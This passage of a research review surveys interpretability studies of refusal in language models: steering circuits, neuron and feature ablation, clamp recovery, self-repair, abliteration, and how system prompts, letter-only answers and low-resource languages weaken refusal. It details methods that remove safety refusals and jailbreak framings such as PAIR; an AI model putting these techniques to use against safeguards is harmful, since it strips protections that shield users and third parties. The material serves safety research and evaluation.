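They also separated attention's selection of earlier tokens from the information it carries from them. Preventing steering from changing the selection weakened its effect by only 9% on average, compared with 64% for preventing it from changing the information, so steering works mostly by changing the information attention carries.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, repeated this kind of analysis in Qwen 2.5 7B with 64 test prompts. Steering lowered refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. Restricting it to 8,000 edges, or 4.12% of the candidates, lowered refusals to 9.4%, preserving 93.4% of the full effect. A random circuit of the same size had no effect. Blocking the 8,000 edges stopped steering from working, while blocking random edges had little effect.

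Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced the effect of a change they added in the middle of the network, and they do not identify these edges as the circuit the model uses for natural refusal. A model can pass on such a change through connections that contribute little to its ordinary refusals. The distinction also matters for their results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A similarly small circuit carried almost all the effect of steering against sycophancy, but the steering direction accounted for only about 30% of the difference in the model's preferences when ordinary instructions made it more or less sycophantic.

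The evidence is stronger for refusal. Disabling 3,000 edges that help produce the refusal direction sharply reduced the model's tendency to begin with a refusal, and restoring only the component along that direction reversed 94% of the drop. However, the researchers had found those edges by deleting the direction and searching for edges that would restore it, so the result doesn't show how a harmful prompt normally produces the direction.

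The number of edges also depends on how researchers search for them. A circuit running from the prompt to the output needed 21,605 edges when Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found it in a single search, but 10,699 when they searched separately for the parts before and after the refusal direction. A circuit's small size may therefore partly reflect an efficient search.

### Small sets of neurons

An MLP consists of many neurons, each of which adds a multiple of its own vector to the residual stream. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and set their activity to zero. The refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell by very different amounts across eight Llama and Qwen chat models. It fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from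 90% to 58% in Qwen 2.5 3B. Larger models did not always show a larger drop.

Editing neurons kept average MMLU accuracy within one point of the original, while steering the residual stream at full strength reduced it almost to zero. This comparison overstates the advantage of editing neurons, because steering at moderate strength suppressed refusal about as well, and the quality of the replies collapsed only at higher strengths.

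The refusal figures come from phrase matching, and a judge that rated the replies' harmfulness found much smaller changes. Refusals fell by an average of 54 points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models, but the harmfulness scores rose by only 6% and 31%. Many replies evidently lost their refusal phrases without becoming very harmful. The baselines are also inconsistent, since the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the prompts in one test and 43% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute this to their using fewer prompts to find the neurons in the second test, but the number of prompts used to find neurons can't affect an unmodified model.

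Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found an even clearer difference between changing a model's wording and making it comply. Zeroing about 50 neurons changed the format of 80% of the replies to 520 harmful prompts, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. These neurons seem to control how the model phrases a refusal rather than whether it refuses. The effect also varied by model family. In a Qwen model, the edit reduced the preference for a first token that refuses over one that complies by 61%, but in Gemma it had no effect.

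Whether neurons control the decision to refuse or only the phrasing may depend on the model. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that take images as well as text. They reset 48 to 130 neurons in each model to their average activity on harmless requests. According to a judge, refusals fell by 9 to 33 points on held-out prompts similar to those used to find the neurons. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models they tested on it.

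On another set of prompts, Li and colleagues divided the drop in refusals measured by the judge by the drop measured by phrase matching. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. At the low end, the model had mostly stopped using stock phrases but still refused. If an edit changes only the wording, its small side effects are little evidence that removing the decision to refuse would be equally harmless.

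### Comparing ways of choosing neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared methods of choosing which parts of a model to edit to add refusals rather than remove them. They zeroed rows of the model's weight matrices. Each row computes one number in the output of an attention or MLP operation. Some methods ranked rows by average activity, while others, called attribution methods, estimated how much each row contributes to a chosen output.

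Eswar and colleagues show that a ranking can stay much the same when computed from different data and still be a poor guide to which rows can be removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking by average activity was almost identical whether they used 8 or 128 text samples (rank correlation 0.994). But removing the 30% of rows it ranked least important raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, produced a slightly less stable ranking (0.965), but removing the rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 98.

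The choice of method also affected refusals. Attribution methods raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests in the same model to between 82% and 95%. Choosing rows by average activity lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%, the opposite of the intended effect.

As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The model refused 81% of hateful requests when they zeroed the rows chosen by one attribution method, and 27% when they zeroed random rows. For medical requests, it refused 77% and 0.3%. The effect therefore depends on which rows are zeroed, not just which layers they are in. This control is stricter than drawing random rows from the whole network, which could fail to produce refusals just because the rows lie in the wrong layers.

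Even so, different sets of rows can install refusal. The top-ranked rows from two attribution methods overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet both sets worked. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons in the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods were evenly matched in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Zeroing a small share of the rows could still cause large side effects. For hateful and criminal requests in Llama 3.1 8B, Eswar and colleagues generally had to zero only 1% to 2% of the rows, and the edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But its GSM8K score fell by 22 to 34 points, and its refusals of harmless prompts on a harder over-refusal benchmark rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, some methods had to zero about 10% of the rows, which reduced the GSM8K score to nearly zero and the MMLU score by about 45 points.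 Zeroing a similar number of random rows caused a similar collapse, so most of that damage probably came from how many rows were zeroed rather than which ones.

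## When suppressed behaviour returns by another route

An edit that suppresses a behaviour may block only the route a model normally uses. In that case, the edited part of the network is a causal handle, because changing it changes the behaviour, but it is not a complete bottleneck, because the behaviour can still occur without it.

Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, a and b, add up to more than 5, and a harmful prompt normally gives a = 4 and b = 2. Setting a to zero lowers the total to 2 and the model complies, so signal a is a causal handle. But it is not a bottleneck, because if something raises b to 6, the model refuses again while a is still zero. If the later layers depend only on the total, then the total is a bottleneck, because the model can't refuse while an experimenter holds the total at 5 or below.

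Most experiments on refusal identify components that can be edited to change whether a model refuses. Complement tests edit everything outside a selected set of components. Because the selected components keep working, these tests can't show whether refusal could return without them.

### Recovery with the clamp still on

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested for bottlenecks directly by clamping sparse features to suppress a behaviour, then adding a small disturbance to the activations to see whether the behaviour could return. The clamp stayed on throughout, including while the model wrote its answer, and the weights and choice of features stayed the same.

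Cui and colleagues also restricted the disturbance to directions that should not affect the clamped features. An autoencoder computes a feature's strength from the activation's projection onto the feature's encoder direction. For example, if that direction is (1,0), adding (0,3) to the activation does not change the feature's strength. In the refusal task, this restriction was only approximate because the clamped features were spread over several layers, so they measured how much the features changed.

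They included only cases in which the original model showed the behaviour and the clamp stopped it. A case counted as a recovery if the behaviour came back.

| Task | Behavior the clamp suppressed | Cases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier detects a text's category from the activations | 74.9% |
| Knowledge suppression | The model answers biology questions correctly | 90 of 91 |
| Grammar | The model completes a sentence with the right name | 37 of 37 |
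| Refusal | The model answers harmful requests | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |

On the probe task, recovery was 81.9% without the restriction, so protecting the clamped features lowered it by only 7 percentage points. In 68% of the cases, the category became detectable again without any clamped feature reactivating.

Most experiments on refusal try to suppress it. In the refusal task, the researchers instead clamped features to make a Gemma model refuse, and the behavior that returned was compliance. The result shows that holding refusal features on doesn't guarantee refusal. It applies to suppressing refusal only by analogy, because the researchers didn't test whether refusal would return after they turned those features off.

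The 95.8% figure also overstates how complete the recovery was. A response counted as recovered if it didn't open with a refusal or a safety warning, and only 15 of the 24 resembled the model's original answer. On a second set of harmful prompts, all 43 responses stopped refusing, but only 19 resembled the originals. Clamping more features did not prevent recovery by the weaker measure, the absence of an opening refusal or warning. With 61 features clamped, all 64 suppressed cases stopped refusing, but only 8 resembled the originals. Cui and colleagues attribute this low resemblance to damage from such a broad clamp, not to the clamp having closed every route.

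### The unexplained remainder as a route

Feature edits normally leave the autoencoder's remainder, e, unchanged. To find out which part of the activation carried the recovered behavior, Cui and colleagues split each disturbance from the refusal task into changes to the clamped features, changes to the other features, and a change to the remainder. They then added each part back separately with the clamp still on.

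The change to the remainder restored compliance in 23 of the 24 cases. The changes to the other features restored it in 2, and the changes to the clamped features restored it in none. When the researchers removed the largest changes to the other features and kept the rest of the disturbance, 21 cases still recovered. In the example with two signals, a would be a clamped feature and b would be part of the remainder, which no edit to the features could alter.

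The zero for the clamped features is unsurprising, because the restriction barely let them change. The gap between the remainder and the other features is more informative but has two possible explanations. The remainder may hold information that the model normally uses when it answers harmful requests. Or the disturbance may be unlike anything the autoencoder learned to rebuild, so that most of it would end up in the remainder regardless of where the model normally carries the behavior. Either way, clamping the features left a usable route to the behavior open, but the test doesn't show that the model uses this route on its own.

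### What an optimized disturbance can show

An optimized disturbance shows what can happen inside a network, but developers usually want to know what ordinary prompts will do. Cui and colleagues accept much of this objection. Their test requires full access to the model and a new disturbance for each input, and they present it as a diagnostic rather than a practical jailbreak. They also say that other autoencoders or broader clamps might give different results.

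The optimization also had a known target. In the knowledge task, it pushed the model towards the correct option, so it may have supplied the answer instead of uncovering knowledge that had survived the clamp. Pushing the model towards a wrong option would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the 90 recovered answers would be weak evidence that the knowledge had survived.

On the second set of refusal prompts, the disturbance's length averaged about 5% of the activations' length, which is some evidence that it didn't simply overwrite the model's state. But a small change in an optimized direction can have a large effect, so the 5% figure doesn't rule that out.

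The objection matters more for some claims than for others. A single recovery refutes the claim that a set of features is a complete bottleneck, but estimating how often suppression will fail in practice requires evidence from ordinary text or from the model's own response to an edit.

### Features that stay dormant until others are gone

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found signs of alternative routes without adding a disturbance. They looked for features whose removal makes Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful prompts. For each prompt, they began with features closely aligned with the refusal direction, then discarded those that hardly affected the probability of a reply beginning with "I". Across 861 prompts, this left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Zeroing the features selected for each prompt made Gemma comply with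 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%.

Many of these features (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them, so zeroing them should have had no effect. But when Prakash and colleagues left them out of the edit, the number of prompts with harmful compliance fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that removing the active features causes some dormant ones to switch on and compensate.

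Such features are easy to miss when they are tested one at a time. Suppose that f₁ has a strength of 6 and keeps f₂ at zero, that f₂ rises to 5 if f₁ is removed, and that the model refuses when the two add up to at least 4. Zeroing f₁ alone leaves a total of 5, and zeroing f₂ alone leaves 6, so the model refuses in both cases and neither feature appears to matter, but the model complies when both are zeroed.

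As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on each prompt. This produced no harmful compliance in Llama and only five cases in Gemma.

However, the dormant features may not be backup detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at the fixed tokens of the chat template, almost always at the marker that opens the text. The model processes that marker before any of the request, so the activation there can't reflect whether the request is harmful. The features could still influence refusal, because later tokens draw on that position. In Gemma, the dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens and were more clearly linked to refusal. Increasing their activation at the opening marker made Gemma describe meditation as "potentially harmful", and increasing it further made Gemma refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced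 only stray uses of the word "no".

Editing one feature often switches on others, even when refusal isn't involved. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in small Pythia models and recorded which features the autoencoder at the next layer selected. These autoencoders keep only the features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. If an autoencoder keeps two features and the top three scores are 5, 4 and 3.9, lowering the 4 to 3.8 removes that feature, and the third feature's value goes from 0 to 3.9. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, zeroing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

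These jumps can exaggerate how much the model's activation changes. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection implied a larger change than the model actually made. On a grammar task, predicting the new selection more accurately also gave worse predictions of the model's output. So a newly active feature is weak evidence of a backup route unless removing it also changes the behavior. Prakash and colleagues showed that removing their dormant features as a group changes the behavior, but they did not show this for each feature.

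### Safety features that other features hold down

A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because other active features push it down. For example, if a harmful request pushes a feature up by 8 and other features push it down by 9, the feature stays inactive even though the request drives it strongly. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied this second kind of inactive feature, which they call suppressed. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

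Swain and Dutta selected 50 features in each of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that were consistently more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. They then zeroed each feature on refused prompts where it was active. Between 78% and 100% of the features turned at least one refusal into compliance, which is a weak test of a feature's effect. The most effective feature in each model produced compliance on 54% to 82.5% of the prompts it was tested on.

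This effect is much larger than the one Luo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, where zeroing one feature never raised coherent harmful compliance above 0.04. The difference may come partly from the prompts, since Swain and Dutta tested each feature only on prompts where it was active. Two of their models were also base models, which have no chat training and may refuse less firmly. But the highest rate, 82.5%, came from a chat model, Gemma 3 4B, so the lack of chat training can't fully explain the difference.

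Swain and Dutta tested whether something similar happens without an edit by using the PAIR attack to rewrite refused requests. The rewritten prompts made the same requests in a different frame, such as fiction or technical documentation. Across three chat models, activation fell in 20 of the 30 features reported, and suppression from other features rose in 19 of those 20. The activation of one feature in Qwen3 1.7B fell from 59.6 to 11.9. This partly answers the objection about optimized disturbances, because readable text can also change these features. It isn't evidence about typical prompts, since the attack kept rewriting each request until the model complied.

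The most effective feature in Gemma 3 4B, which reached 82.5%, became 16% more active under the jailbreaks, and the model complied anyway. Although changing that feature strongly affects refusal, its activity alone wasn't enough to make the model refuse.

Swain and Dutta also amplified the features that suppress a given safety feature, without changing the prompt. Amplifying them to eight times their normal strength lowered the safety feature's activation by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers lowered the activation by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. The suppressing features probably affect other parts of the network too, so some of the compliance may not depend on the safety feature.

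Restoring a single safety feature during a jailbreak rarely brought refusal back. This is consistent with refusal depending on the combined strength of several features. Suppose three features each have a strength of 4 and the model refuses when their total exceeds 10. Removing one leaves 8, so the model complies. If a jailbreak lowers all three to 2, restoring one to 4 raises the total only from 6 to 8, and the model still complies.

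*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses a toy network to show how a model can retain information about a feature it no longer reports. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then rebuilds them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, without changing how it compressed the inputs. Its output for B is ReLU(s + b), where s is a score computed from the four numbers and b is a constant bias. If s is 3 when B is present and 1 when it is absent, a bias of −5 makes the output zero in both cases. With a bias of −2, the outputs are 1 and 0, so B is detectable again.

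Restoring only the bias raised the probability that an input with B outscores one without it from 0.505, close to chance, to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the hidden score also made the output larger, but this probability fell to 0.159 because the network now responded mostly to inputs without B. A larger output is therefore not enough to show recovery.

Suppression was more thorough when training could also change the compressed representation. Restoring the bias then gave only 0.501. A more flexible classifier could still detect B from the four numbers with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression, so some information about B remained. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

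### Self-repair

When an experimenter ablates part of a network, later layers can partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it rarely made up the whole loss.

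Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before computing its output, a model rescales the final activation according to its length. For example, rescaling (3,4) to length 1 gives (0.6,0.8). If an ablation sets the first number to zero, the activation becomes (0,4), which rescales to (0,1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

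Other cases do seem to involve backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the name. Ablating all three changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Ablating the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, so measurements made before the ablation may not reveal it.

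In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components constantly counteract a signal, and do so less when the signal is weaker. They dispute the idea that backups switch on when a component is removed. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a later one subtracts 0.3 for each point added, leaving a net gain of 7. Removing the first component then lowers the score by 7 rather than 10, as if a backup had supplied the other 3.

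To compare the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal while four chat models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should not respond until the signal falls below some level, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to it. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. Both tasks have one-word answers, so it isn't clear that the same account applies to refusals.

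*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that layers oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

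The dormant refusal features don't settle the dispute, because an autoencoder sets low feature values to zero, which could make a smoothly rising signal look like a feature that suddenly switches on. The answer matters for predicting an edit's effect, since researchers can measure opposition that is already active before the edit but may not be able to measure a fully dormant backup.

Even when researchers remove the refusal direction at every layer, later layers could still produce refusal through another direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests stronger self-repair as one reason a newer release might keep refusing after the same edit. Developers can also train a model to rebuild refusal after ablation. Self-repair may also make an edit's effect harder to predict from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for the same attention head varied widely between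 tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss.

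## The same intervention under different prompts

The same edit to the same model can suppress most refusals on one set of prompts and far fewer on another. Researchers have seen this after changing the system prompt, the answer format, the language or the subject. The direction used for the edit also depends on the prompts researchers used to estimate it.

### System prompts

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of three Llama 2 and three Qwen models, then gave them 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table shows how often each model complied, according to HarmBench's classifier.

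| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the default prompts does not seem to fully explain the difference between the models. Llama 2's prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to two of the edited Qwen models, harmful compliance fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. Across 12 system-prompt settings, compliance averaged 30.0% in the 7B Llama 2 model, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in the 7B Qwen model, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

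The wording of the default prompts therefore can't explain the difference alone. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general, but they did not test this systematically. If they are right, the edited Llama 2 models may have refused partly because they were following an instruction in the system prompt, which need not involve the refusal direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, even five directions failed to control refusals when the model had been instructed to decline everything, which offers some support for this explanation. Arditi and colleagues also probably estimated the refusal direction without a system prompt, since the chat templates they list don't contain one.

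### Answering with a single letter

Many tests of dangerous knowledge use multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) examines how this format affects refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It uses WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and an open-ended version made by removing the answer options. Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. When given the options and told to reply with a letter, both models almost always did so, even on questions they had refused in open-ended form. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they never refused.

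The refusal direction was much less active in the multiple-choice version. On questions that Llama usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity to the direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice version. For benign prompts it was about 0.03. Cosine similarity also falls when an activation grows in other directions, but the activations would have had to triple in length to explain the whole drop. Qwen's values were all close to zero and it refused few questions, so its result is only suggestive.

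The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the change. Epifantsev and colleagues used the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I" as a sign of refusal. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction to a prompt that already contained the options lowered this probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

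They argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They estimated the next token from the activations at each layer. Llama settled on a letter abruptly, about halfway through the network, while in open-ended questions the refusal token became more likely gradually. They then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The chosen heads therefore have a specific effect, but it is small compared with the drop from 0.5 to 0.05, and in Qwen refusal did not return at all.

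A high WMDP score shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge in conversation. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama, the probabilities of the answer letters stayed about the same, while the sign of refusal weakened on open-ended questions. A model that had lost its safety refusals could therefore get the same WMDP score as the original. MMLU probably misses some side effects for a similar reason. If the refusal direction is barely active when a model picks a letter, removing it should hardly change the score, even if it changes the model's ordinary replies.

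### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model may stop refusing a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues looked for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and for refusal at the last token of the template that follows it. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused much less often without the closing template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

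Prompts were sorted by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations grouped by harmfulness, even for harmful prompts it answered and harmless prompts it refused. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. The difference in mean activations at the first position gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gave a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

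Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

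This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the classification, because adding that direction also changed the answer about the bomb to "No". The refusal direction may just make negative words more likely, in which case the "No" about the cake isn't evidence of how the model classified the request. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words that fit the context.

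Geometry helps explain why the harm signal can survive when an experimenter suppresses refusal. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, removing one leaves

√(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

of the other's length. Ablating the refusal direction would therefore leave nearly all of the harmfulness direction in place. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal stayed largely unchanged when they trained models further to accept harmful requests. They built a detector from the signal, and in Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

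In the main experiment of *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models from four families. Each family had three versions: before chat training, after it, and after removal of the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts gave each new prompt a score. AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, averaged 0.982, and removing the refusal direction changed it by at most 0.003.

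However, the versions without chat training did almost as well, with AUROC differing by at most 0.013 within a family. The signal may therefore reflect dangerous subject matter, which a model can learn to recognize from ordinary text, rather than an assessment that it shouldn't answer. The fact that a classifier can read the signal also doesn't show that the model uses it.

The harm direction also depended heavily on where Llorente-Saguer measured it. Directions taken from the whole prompt and from the last template token were about 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.29), even though they came from the same prompts and the same layer. Some of the difference between Zhao and colleagues' two directions may therefore come from measuring them at different positions.

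### Transfer between languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction estimated in English sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in all of them. Directions estimated in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which would explain the transfer.

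Yoruba was the exception, because the models often complied with harmful requests in it before any edit. Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% of them in Yoruba and fewer than 8% in every other language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

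When compliance is already 92%, an edit can raise it by at most 8 points. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining gap each edit closed:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, which closed 0.75 of the 0.76 gap to full compliance (Δ ≈ 0.99). The English and Belarusian directions closed at least 56% of the gap in most cases, although the Belarusian one closed only 13% of it in Bashkir. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 0.06, close to the original 0.05, while ablating the Tajik direction raised it to 0.33. The Tajik direction had little effect in Tajik, and the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 0.88 to 0.72. The resulting Δ of −1.30 is large only because the original gap was about 0.12.

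These failures are unsurprising if the model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik. If it answers most harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, the difference between the two sets can't contain much information about refusal. Adding the English direction did lower compliance in these languages, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik, but the model still complied much more often than in Belarusian, where compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01.

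In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra investigated why models refuse much less often in some languages. They translated 385 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into 17 languages, which they grouped with English into four tiers by the amount of training data available. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated harmful prompts in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. But a classifier could still distinguish the model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones in the top three tiers (AUROC of at least 0.85). It did worse in the bottom tier, approaching chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

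They conclude that most of these failures occur because the harm signal doesn't overlap enough with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The harm directions for the top-tier languages were 40° to 65° from the English ones, while those for the bottom-tier languages were almost perpendicular to the English ones.

This explanation is plausible, but poorly estimated directions would also look nearly perpendicular. If it is correct, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation between the two was positive in Qwen (0.53) but negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). The failure rates may also be too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

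### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

A direction estimated from generic harmful requests can also affect refusals on a subject those requests didn't cover. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues tested this with their direction, which they had estimated without suicide or self-harm prompts. They first tried it on new harmful requests. Phi-4 Mini refused 95% of these before ablation and 12% afterwards, while Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 87% to refusing 2%. Ablating a random direction instead left the rates at 94% and 89%.

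They then tested posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts. A judge model labeled refusals and checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The table shows the results for posts from Reddit, where a reply counts as risky if the judge found at least one fault.

| Condition | Phi-4 Mini, refused | Phi-4 Mini, risky | Llama 3.1 8B, refused | Llama 3.1 8B, risky |
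|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.3% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 18.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| Random direction ablated | 31.4% | 47.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| Clinicians' guidance in the prompt | 1.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Ablation made the models more willing to reply but also made their replies worse. The share of risky replies rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other. The share of replies that mentioned the risk of suicide fell from 49.8% to 38.4% for Phi and from 73.7% to 52.6% for Llama. Even if a harm signal survives in the activations, it may have less influence on what the model writes.

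The clinicians' guidance lowered activations along the refusal direction, so in another experiment Goel and colleagues lowered them by the same amount without giving the guidance. Refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 35.3% to 15.2% in Phi, and random shifts of equal size did not reproduce the effect. Refusals also fell in Llama, but random shifts had a similar effect, so the drop can't be attributed to the refusal direction.

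The refusal rates come from samples in which the model had originally refused half the posts. When Goel and colleagues generated replies from the unmodified models again, the models refused only about 35%. Whether a model refuses a particular post therefore seems to depend partly on chance, so a single reply to each prompt may mislead about how an edit affects that prompt.

### How the contrast set shapes a direction

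Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two sets differ in topic and style as well as harm. The difference in means is roughly

r = r_refusal + r_harm + r_topic + r_style.

Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts from one benchmark all ended in a full stop, while the Alpaca prompts usually did not. A classifier using only punctuation could separate the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before measuring anything.

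*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem with a harmfulness direction measured at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues used. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the last token explained how far prompts extended along the direction, so the researchers stopped comparing the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction. Punctuation could have influenced Zhao and colleagues' direction too, but that would not easily explain why adding their direction made a model call a cake harmful.

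Matching the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts made the intervention less effective in Petrov (2026), *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*. The experiment used Qwen 3.5 2B and 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. The matched harmless prompts covered the same subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity for the hacking category. With 400 unmatched Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, Petrov found directions at six layers whose removal eliminated all ten refusals in the test. With the matched prompts, no edit eliminated more than one refusal.

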